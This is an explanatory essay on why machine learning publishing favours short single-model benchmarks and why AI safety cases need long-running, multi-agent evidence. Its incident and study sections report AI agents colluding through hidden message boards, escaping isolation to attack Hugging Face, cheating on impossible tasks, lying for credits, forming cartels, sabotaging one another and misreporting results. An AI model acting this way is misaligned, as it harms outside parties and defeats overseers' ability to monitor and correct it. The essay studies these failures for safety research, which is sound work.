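# Why machine learning publishing favours single-model benchmark results over longitudinal and multi-system studies

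## Two kinds of study and how machine learning papers are published

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs, called models, learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers publish mainly through conferences, the best known of which are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The typical published experiment is short. A researcher tests one model on a fixed set of tasks and reports the score. Studies that follow an AI system for weeks, or examine how several systems affect one another, are much less common, and one proposed explanation is the way the field publishes.

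The strongest testable version of the explanation compares two studies that would teach a reader equally much about how AI systems behave. One takes a few days and tests a single model, while the other takes six weeks or involves several interacting systems. According to the explanation, researchers are more likely to start and finish the short study, and reviewers are more likely to accept it. Comparing equally informative studies rules out the possibility that long studies are rare because they teach little. However, six weeks of work takes more time and resources than a few days of work under any system of publication, so even a clear preference for the short study would not by itself show that conferences are responsible.

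This complaint predates today's AI systems. In *Technology, Conferences and Community*, Grudin summarized a series of commentaries from 2009 which argued that computer science's turn to conferences had led to "deadline-driven short-term research" at the expense of journals.

### Benchmarks, agents and runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or methods. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the classic method, in which researchers split the data in two, train models on one part however they like, and rank the models on the other. MMLU, a well-known benchmark for language models, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score.

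The essay describes competition on leaderboards as the main way the field has advanced. As a reason to trust leaderboards, it points out that image recognition models kept their ranking from one dataset to another even when their scores changed. Rankings on newer benchmarks that pool many tasks are less stable, because adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones. Still, short benchmark studies deserve some of their popularity, however much conferences add to it.

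A baseline is an existing method or model against which researchers compare a new result. In an ablation, they remove or change one component of a system, such as its memory, to see what that component contributes. Both are best suited to studies that propose a method. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing negative results, describes the field's usual null hypothesis as the claim that a new method predicts no better than existing ones, and a negative result as a failure to reject that hypothesis. An account of how a deployed system drifted over two months proposes no method, so by these definitions it is neither a positive nor a negative result.

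An agent is an AI model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out many steps, such as searching the web, sending a message, or reading the notes it made yesterday. A run is one complete execution of an experiment from its starting state. When many agents share an environment, the whole population's history is one run.

A longitudinal study observes the same system, population or deployment repeatedly over an extended period. Sometimes the people using a system change during that period. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that novelty effects wear off, and that users gradually learn what a tool can do and turn it to purposes its designers never planned. A single session can miss all of these changes. A multi-system study examines several interacting agents or models and measures an outcome for the group, such as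 whether a shared rule holds or a false report spreads.

### Duration and number of systems

A study can be short or long, and it can involve one AI system or several that interact. The claim combines these two properties, but they vary independently, so there are four combinations.

Most agent benchmarks are short and involve one system. In SWE-bench, for example, an agent tries to resolve reported problems in real software projects. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) groups SWE-bench with four other popular benchmarks as tests of a single agent on bounded tasks with clear success criteria.

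A long study can also involve only one system. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had one instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. This counts as a single-system study, despite all the interaction, because the customers were people.

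Project Sid, by the company Altera AI, was short and involved many systems. Altera placed large populations of agents in the video game Minecraft and, according to Akkil and colleagues, ran them for four hours, or 12 days of game time. *Emergence World* is a long study with many systems. Its researchers ran five copies of a simulated town in parallel for 15 days of real time. In each of four towns, all the agents were built on the same model, with a different model for each town, and the fifth town had a mixture. Despite all the activity inside the towns, the study has only five runs, one for each condition.

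Long studies and multi-system studies face different obstacles. A multi-system experiment like Project Sid takes four hours, which fits before any deadline, so if reviewers reject it, deadlines are not the reason. An experiment in which a single AI system runs a shop for a month can't be repeated in the few days authors have to answer reviewers, but no one has to work out which of several agents caused what. Evidence that deadlines hurt long studies is therefore little guide to how multi-system studies fare, and vice versa.

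### From submission to decision

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, counted 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026 from 76,159 authors, with 17,886 reviewers to read them. The organisers recruited some of the reviewers as volunteers, and the conference required others to review in return for submitting papers.

The big three conferences follow similar steps. Authors upload an anonymous paper by a fixed deadline. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) limits the main text to nine pages; appendices can be longer, but reviewers need not read supplementary material. These limits suit an experiment whose result fits in one table better than one whose evidence is a six-week log. The organisers match papers to reviewers, partly using the reviewers' bids. Each reviewer writes an assessment and recommends a decision to an area chair. The area chair is a researcher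 who manages the paper's reviewers, leads their discussion and writes a summary judgement called a meta-review. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, go over borderline papers and help the program chairs, who run the process, settle the final list of accepted papers.

Before the decision, authors can respond to the reviews during the rebuttal period. At NeurIPS, they first write a response to each review, then discuss the paper with the reviewers and area chair, who finally confer alone. Authors may report new results in their responses, but they may not upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. The organisers adopted this rule to spare authors a rushed revision. The rebuttal period is long enough to run an extra ablation overnight, but too short to repeat a month-long experiment.

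At ICLR, authors and reviewers exchange comments publicly on a website called OpenReview. According to *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), the process there takes three to four months from deadline to decision. If a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version and present it at the conference, and the paper enters the published record. If it is rejected, they can revise it and try elsewhere, but only at one venue at a time, since NeurIPS forbids authors to submit the same work to another archival venue while it is under review.

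NeurIPS has a separate track for papers about evaluation. Under its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), the track follows the same timeline as the main one, so authors running long tests gain no time by choosing it.

### Journals, preprints and company reports

In most sciences, researchers present work at a conference before publishing it in a journal. In computer science, the conference paper is the final publication, and researchers often rank it as high as a journal article or higher. In *Beyond Journals*, Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for the shift to conferences: companies can survey a year's main results in one place, researchers meet and get quick feedback, and deadlines announced in advance make publication fast and predictable. Conference papers also matter for careers. At the Technion in Israel, a doctoral candidate needs a first-author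 paper at a top-ranked conference, and ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, includes top conferences but not journals in its membership criteria. But Hungarian evaluators still count journal articles, and Tapolcai and colleagues wrote partly to complain about this. They also concede that fast publication built on deadlines cannot replace the long, detailed review that journals offer. Machine learning also has journals that accept papers all year round, and NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 of their papers to be presented at its meeting.

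Researchers can also bypass review, at least for a time, by posting a preprint, a manuscript that goes online after only basic screening, usually within days. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in computing about preprints. The interviewees post them to put a date on an idea before a rival publishes it, to gain readers, and to keep rejected work in view. Several complained that hiring, tenure and grant committees give preprints little formal credit.

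A preprint thus frees a long study from the conference calendar, but it doesn't remove competition from other researchers. One doctoral student recalled being able to spend a year on a good problem, but said that now "we sort of have to look for some low-hanging fruit". He blamed the pace of the field and the pressure of social media. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that these pressures would remain even if conferences had no deadlines.

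Companies have a third option, which is to publish on their own websites. Anthropic released Project Vend this way, so it didn't have to satisfy a reviewer's request for baselines. A company can fund a month-long experiment and has no conference deadline to meet. It also decides alone which experiments the public hears about, and it publishes the results without independent review.

### Three points at which a study can be lost

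A study can fail to reach print because nobody starts it, because the researchers abandon it before submission, or because reviewers reject it. The chance of publication is a product of three chances:

P(published) = P(started) × P(submitted, if started) × P(accepted, if submitted)

Small disadvantages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a long study has 80% of a short study's chance at each of three steps towards publication. It is then published about half as often (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), although no single step looks very unfair. One severe disadvantage and two fair steps could give the same result, but the remedy would differ. For example, more favourable reviewing would not help if the main problem were that long studies are rarely started.

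Published papers show only the results that reached publication. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) gives an example from one area, the use of machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. There must have been more failures than these abstracts report. Researchers may have dropped them or presented them as successes, or reviewers may have rejected them, but the count cannot show which happened.

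Rejection is the easiest loss to observe, though how easy depends on the conference. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) compares the conferences' policies. ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews and keeps rejected papers visible. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets rejected authors opt in. ICML kept all reviews closed until 2025 and now releases those of accepted papers. Only ICLR's archive therefore lets researchers compare the outcomes of long and short submissions without depending on which rejected authors opted in.

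Even ICLR's archive is selective. Of the 2,385 people who completed the survey by Rao and colleagues, about 30% said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences. The most common worry was that later reviewers would hold a visible rejection against the paper. If researchers who do unusual studies expect rejection more often than others do, the archive underrepresents their work. Rejection also doesn't always keep a paper from being published, since the next conference may accept it.

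Preprints make public some finished work that never appeared at a conference. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints eventually appear in a reviewed venue. The rest include both papers that reviewers rejected and papers that nobody submitted for review.

Studies abandoned before submission leave almost no trace, because OpenReview's records begin with a submission. Finding them takes a complete list of the studies that were run. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) used such a list, from a programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, and traced all 221 studies on it. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the loss occurred before submission, because researchers did not write up their results. The paper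 compared strong and null results, not long and short studies, so its findings are only a warning for machine learning. A gap in the published record that seems to be caused by reviewers may have arisen before they saw any papers.

There is no list of studies that nobody began, so the remaining way to learn about them is to ask researchers. In a 2022 survey reported in *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked more than 500 AI researchers in the United States how often in the past two years they had declined, revised or abandoned a project for lack of computing power, data or people. Respondents declined and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing power, and 43% had never turned a project down for lack of computing power. The survey did not cover conference deadlines or the length of projects, but a similar questionnaire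 could.

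## Which safety claims need long-running or multi-system evidence

The shortage of long-running and multi-system studies matters most to people who must decide whether an AI system is safe to release. Many of them want to base that decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers and hospitals have since adopted safety cases, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety policies.

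*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. In the paper's example, the objective is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The scope allows for a year of expected improvements in the prompts and software around the model, after which the developer must write a new case. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

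A safety case covers a period of time, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the deployment window. In that paper, a safety case also covers everything the developer deploys together, which could include millions of copies of a model and the software and staff that monitor them. A one-hour test of one model supports such a claim only if we also infer that a system safe in short trials stays safe for months, and that systems safe on their own are safe together.

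### From one-hour trials to a month of operation

Suppose testers put an agent through 1,000 independent one-hour trials and it never fails. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If the chance of failure in an hour is p, the chance of 1,000 clean trials is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 1000 ≈ 3/1000

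Statisticians call this shortcut, three divided by the number of clean trials, the rule of three. A bound of 0.3% per hour sounds reassuring, but a 30-day month has 720 hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a month is

1 − 0.997^720 ≈ 0.885

or about 88%. The agent may in fact never fail, since 0.3% is only an upper bound. But 1,000 clean hours can't distinguish that agent from one that fails in most months.

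More testing can solve this problem, and the tests need not be long. If the hourly rate is constant, about 42,000 clean hours are enough to show with 95% confidence that the monthly risk is below 5%. Testers could collect them in 42,000 one-hour trials or in 59 month-long ones. A company that can run 2,000 agents at once could finish the short trials in a day. Neither short nor long trials are practical for showing that a risk is very small. By the same method, testing for the objective in Buhl and colleagues' example would take 30 million years of clean operation. A safety case for a risk that small needs arguments about how the system works and how its developer built it. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, with testing as only one step.

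Long runs are necessary when the failure rate changes with running time. Suppose an agent's hourly failure rate starts at zero and rises by one in 100,000 every hour. Its chance of failing in the first hour is one in 200,000, so it would complete 42,000 one-hour trials without a failure about 81% of the time. Yet its chance of failing within a month is about 93%. More one-hour trials would only make the estimate for the first hour more precise. If most faults appear early instead, extrapolating from short trials overstates the monthly risk.

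The failure rate might rise for several reasons. An agent with memory reads its own earlier notes, so it can later treat a mistake in them as fact. Its context, the text the model takes in at each step, fills with material that no tester chose. Its actions also change its surroundings, which then affect what it does next. Clymer and colleagues call systems "drifters" if their preferences shift subtly the longer they run, but they list drifters as a possibility and give no measurements. Agents complete fewer long tasks than short ones, but this doesn't show whether the rate rises, because a constant hourly failure rate would produce the same pattern.

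Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers lengthen running times in stages and watch for a steady increase in violations. This works if systems fail separately and at a gradually rising rate, but it may give no warning if many fail at once.

### From safe systems to a safe group

Clymer and colleagues propose assessing a large deployment by first breaking it into small subsystems, such as one agent and the model that monitors it. Developers would assess each subsystem alone and then assess what the subsystems could do in combination. Assessing the combination is much harder. Clymer and colleagues consider it impractical, for example, to train a thousand AI systems to coordinate a takeover of a mock company to find out whether they could.

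Systems' individual failure rates don't determine how often they fail together. Suppose that an agent and two monitors each fail on 1% of dangerous inputs. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on one input in a million, but if all three fail on the same inputs, the rate is one in a hundred. Testers can find some shared weaknesses by giving each model the same inputs, one model at a time, but this won't reveal failures that occur because one system has influenced another.

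*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In one of the report's experiments, two models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. A pair of unspecialized models failed in 2 of 40 simulations, while a pair with one model trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules failed in 31 of 40. Each specialized model had learned a rule that works when the other drivers follow it too.

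Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for others. The report describes a benchmark in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The shared resource survived only 54% of the time, even with the most advanced of the 15 language models tested.

Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, adopters' profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude, although the evidence is higher margins rather than an observed agreement.

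The report also names seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. It doesn't claim that the list is complete or that the factors never overlap.

| Risk factor | How it can cause a group to fail |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, which leads to deception, conflict or poor coordination |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or connections alters the behaviour of the whole group |
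| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices among agents, favours undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, so they miss agreements that would benefit everyone |
| Emergent agency | The group acquires goals or abilities that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new vulnerabilities |

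Studying some of these factors requires several systems but little time, since the two driving models could clash in a single encounter. Selection and mutual adaptation take repeated rounds, so claims about them need long-running evidence from several systems, the kind that the 15-day simulation *Emergence World* was built to collect.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Both inferences have failed in real incidents. William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses three such incidents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

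The largest incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some of them left messages for one another on a shared internal server, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a problem that built up over two months. An agent in a training run left the first note for other agents on 12 May. An internal team noticed some of the messages in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant they were. On 4 July the agents' activity took the server down. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, but by 8 July agents in the new tests had set up another message board.

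The rule of three is unreliable here because it assumes independent trials. Each agent began with a fresh task, but the server kept what earlier agents had written, so a thousand trials that share a server in this way may be closer to one run than to a thousand independent ones.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Once one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. They judged that the group had reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One reason was that some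 agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks but produced information for the rest.

That judgement is plausible, but no one ran the comparison with isolated agents that would test it. The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors. The 90% figure describes an unusual population. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board were mostly stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson notes that such agents may have been especially open to influence. He also wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the others. But OpenAI reported the same day that some agents declined to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

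The second incident also involved tests that were less separate than they looked. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get harmful code into a real software project during a security test. Instances of the model had coordinated with agents in other test runs through public websites and used accounts that other agents had created.

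In the third case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people directed the agents. A hacking group used Anthropic's model Claude for espionage by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to separate sub-agents. Safeguards that judged each piece alone did not detect the overall purpose. Of the three incidents, this one shows most clearly that a system can be unsafe even when each part looks safe. The attack required neither a long run nor any change in the agents' goals.

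All three incidents involve agents working together too well. Conflict between agents has so far appeared mainly in experiments. In one, described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave agents incompatible instructions and had them work on the same software. According to Anderson's summary, the agents often tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to sabotage.

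### What tests of one model can settle

Single-model tests might also have revealed the danger behind these incidents. OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to obtain a higher score, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorized communication, and the adoption of other agents' goals. Testers can look for the first two in a single model. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A tester could give one agent an impossible task and see whether it stops. Testers could even partly test whether a model adopts other agents' goals by showing it a message from an invented colleague.

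Some of the remedies also apply to one agent at a time. OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of its public product. It also says its current monitors, which read each agent's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That second result may overstate the monitors' performance, since OpenAI improved them during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

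The same reasoning applies to other group failures. Anyone could have predicted the clash between the driving models by asking each one separately which way to pull over. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models improve, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because better abilities don't remove the incentives behind them. In a simulated market, Claude models lied to rivals and formed cartels. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to particular parts of the models' training, and that the behaviour disappeared when the company left those parts out for a later model. The market revealed a problem that came from a disposition in each model.

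Testing a single model doesn't show how the agents in a group are connected, which can affect whether a harmful goal spreads. Suppose a model adopts such a goal from 2% of the messages that urge it to, and each agent that adopts the goal then posts one such message. If ten agents read each message, it converts 0.2 agents on average and the goal dies out, but if 100 agents read it, it converts two and the goal spreads. Tests of one model can measure the 2% but not the number of readers, and agents may find connections that nobody planned, as they did at OpenAI.

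Some safety claims need no evidence from long runs. The simplest safety argument, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, is that the system can't cause the harm even if it tries. If a model fails at much easier versions of a dangerous task, running it for a month adds little evidence. The developer still has to consider whether later modifications, or many copies working together, could make the harm possible. Anderson cites an Anthropic result in which groups of agents found about as many software flaws as single agents when both processed the same amount of text.

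A developer can also narrow the claim to fit the evidence. If an agent restarts every hour with its memory erased, one-hour trials resemble its actual use. The restart must also clear every place where agents can leave something for their successors. At OpenAI, those places would have included a server outside the agents' isolated computers.

Developers can avoid long-run evidence with an inability argument (the system cannot cause harm) or a control argument (safeguards would stop it from causing harm), but both become harder to use as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that both will fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Developers would then need a trustworthiness argument, which holds that the system could cause harm but reliably does not. Clymer and colleagues' version has an explicit premise that the good behaviour seen in tests will continue throughout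 the deployment window. If the window is a year and the agents keep their memories and talk to one another, short tests of one model leave most of that premise unsupported.

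## What long-running and multi-system studies have found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 followed AI systems, alone or in groups, over long periods. If a short test of one model would have given the same results, little is lost when researchers skip the longer study.

A short test can miss a behaviour that takes time, or other agents, to develop. It can also miss a behaviour that would appear within minutes, because no tester thought to create the situation that triggers it. In that case, one long study may be enough to reveal the situation, and researchers can then study the behaviour with short tests.

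### Survival and crime in five simulated towns

The agents in Emergence World lived in a town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI gave each agent a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator, a choice of more than 120 actions, and a memory that lasted for the whole run. Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also give credits away or steal them. Any proposal that won 70% of the vote took effect, even one to remove an agent.

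The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software made them all possible. Each of the five towns began with ten agents. In the mixed-model town, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. In the table, crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, and deceptions include only those the researchers confirmed against the town's records.

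| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers ran each town several times and found the same overall pattern, but they report only one representative run per town, so readers can't tell how much chance affected the numbers. They make no statistical claim about how the models rank. To limit costs, they also used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

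The instructions also encouraged agents to misbehave. Every agent had to maintain its "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others as ways to do so, though they also said that violence was a crime. The intelligence specialist's role included taking whatever it could. The crime totals therefore reflect how the models acted under pressure to misbehave, and are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

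Grok's town collapsed in about four days. The fighting began within hours, when one agent punched another and the victim hit back at once. Little more than an hour later, a third agent stole the victim's credits. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they neglected the actions they needed to survive, and all of them died within seven days, according to Akkil and colleagues' account on the company's website. Testers could have found both problems in less than 15 days. An afternoon with a group of Grok agents would have revealed the violence. A tester could look for GPT-5-mini's failure by giving a single agent simulated neighbours and an energy supply that drains quickly.

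The Gemini town is better evidence for the value of long runs. An automatic classifier flagged about 33 violations a day there in the first five days and 73 a day in the last five, so a five-day study would have found less than half the later rate. The town had ten agents throughout, so population growth can't explain the rise. However, the flags include failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, and the agents may have done more each day later in the run. Akkil and colleagues describe the growth in actual crimes as nearly linear, which would mean the daily rate stayed about the same.

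### The same models in mixed company

The mixed town showed how each model's agents behaved when they lived with other models, which no test of one model could show. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4% to 0.5%, and Claude's from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They argue that developers should therefore assess the safety of the whole population and its environment as well as that of each model.

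Of the four changes, only Grok's is clearly large. The Grok agents took 2,277 actions in the mixed town. At the rate of the all-Grok town, they would have committed about 105 violations, and they committed 10. But a change of norms is not the only possible explanation, because much of the violence among the Grok agents was retaliation. Suppose each violation provokes r further violations on average. One unprovoked violation then leads to a chain whose expected length is

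1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.9, the chain has ten violations, and if nobody retaliates, it has one. A town full of retaliating agents could be ten times as violent as another even if its agents started fights no more often. Retaliation may be only part of the answer. The Grok agents in the mixed town had plenty of provocation from Gemini agents who set fire to buildings, yet they rarely responded with crimes. They also held only three of the ten roles, so the two groups of Grok agents had different instructions.

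Testers could measure how often a single Grok agent starts fights and how often it hits back when attacked. They would also need to know which other agents live in the town to work out how much violence would result.

Gemini's decline of 1.1 percentage points between the towns is too small to interpret, because the individual rates of its three agents in the mixed town varied much more, from 0.6% to 7.8%. Two of them, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of that town's 237 violations, while the third, Anchor, committed three. Their roles don't obviously explain this, since Anchor was the one instructed to stir up conflict. GPT-5-mini's two rates are based on only two and five crimes.

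Claude's change rests on three violations, all by an agent called Kade and all in one quarrel. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it two times. In the all-Claude town, the agent with Kade's role took 1,826 actions without a violation. But even at the mixed-town rate of 3 violations in 4,122 actions, it would have had a 26% chance of a clean record:

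(1 − 3/4122)^1826 ≈ 0.26

The other nine Claude agents in that town also committed no crimes, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but none of them had a neighbour who kept burning down their home. Kade's behaviour looks more like revenge than the gradual adoption of a group's norms. A tester could check for revenge in minutes by giving one Claude model a memory of the fires and an opportunity to steal, though the idea for that test came from the simulation.

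The counts behind these rates are also uncertain. The website account by Akkil and colleagues lists 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another. It also counts Kade's threat as a violation, although its definition covers only punches, theft and arson. These discrepancies are too small to explain Grok's tenfold drop, but they are another reason to be cautious about the smaller changes.

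### Deception in the town without crime

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, when the town's ledger showed it still had credits.

To find such cases, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 actions from the five towns. They then checked each flagged deception against the records of payments, votes and other actions. Outside the Claude town, they confirmed only 21 of the 52 flags, rejected 14 and could not settle the other 17, most of which concerned grand claims that left no trace in the records. The rejected flags included truthful complaints about real thefts and fires, which a study relying on the automatic count would have counted as deception.

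The classifier did better in the Claude town, where the researchers confirmed 18 of 29 flags. The other 11 came from two declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the rest of the town would react, and the researchers set these aside.

They found other evidence that talk of wrongdoing was a poor guide to actual wrongdoing. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, no bribe was completed and only two vote trades went through. In one of those trades, the recipient returned the money.

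The deception totals don't show that Claude is the least honest model. A false claim sent to five agents counts as five deceptions, and all 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. Its ten agents also survived to the end, so they had far more time to deceive one another than the Grok agents, who committed four confirmed deceptions in about four days.

The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days. The first two flags came on the tenth day and the other 27 over the following week. A week-long study would have found neither crime nor deception there. Akkil and colleagues report that each town's general fate was clear within a week, which would help researchers predict the outcomes of long runs. But the first week would not have helped them predict the deceptions in the Claude town.

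This is the study's best evidence that some problems appear only in long runs. However, it comes from a single run, and the classifier may have missed subtler lies earlier. It also doesn't prove that deception needs ten days to develop. If the agents lied because of the state of the town's economy by then, a tester could set up the same economy on the first day.

### A community that has run for more than a year

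Emergence AI started each town from scratch and ended it after about two weeks. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, has run a single community of agents for over a year. It began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day. The agents run on models from several companies, and each has its own computer and memory file. They talk in a group chat and pursue goals that last one to three weeks, such as running a charity fundraiser.

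In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes what she saw as an outside observer of the village. She compares it to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. It has no comparison group, and its members and goals keep changing. Her account can therefore establish that a failure happened, but not how often such failures happen or what causes them.

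Many of the failures involve memory. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary, and the next session starts from that summary. Agents tend to keep their conclusions more reliably than their doubts about them.

During a project to reduce global poverty, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, which was probably automatic. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and noted in memory that future messages should mention the reply. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to screen more than 100 million people and had cut its screening time by 90%.

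A single agent might inflate a claim in the same way by repeatedly summarizing its notes, and testers could check for that in an afternoon. But testing one agent would not show them other agents picking up the claim and repeating it until several sources seemed to have confirmed it.

Agents in the village can also trust group agreement over records. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced logs showing the time of the message. Some agents still couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologized for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in its own records.

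Corrections from people don't always help. When a technical fault disabled one agent during the game, the others voted it out. An administrator confirmed the next day that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the disabled agent had falsely claimed technical problems. That memory entry is more worrying than the vote for a safety case that relies on people to correct agents, because it could influence decisions long after everyone has forgotten the correction.

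Much shorter experiments have found the same deference to a group. Kozobarich cites one in which agents heard others present persuasive but false evidence about facts they could have checked, and later remembered the false version. Some failures in the village were also quick. Agents looking for a task to give human helpers took five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a worldwide network of buried time capsules with an analytics dashboard. Testers can find these tendencies without waiting a year. The long record also shows what happened later, when false versions of events entered the memory files and the village's written history.

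### Agents that run a business

A single agent can also go wrong without interacting with other agents. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misinterpreted the condition for business failure as ten days without sales, when it was actually ten consecutive days of failing to pay a daily fee. The agent searched for a nonexistent support team and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the fee, the agent sent an emergency email about unauthorized charges.

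A short test could have caught the original misunderstanding. The later confusion arose because the business continued after the agent thought its job was over. A typical short test would have ended when the agent said it had finished. But the study needed only one AI system and ran in simulated time.

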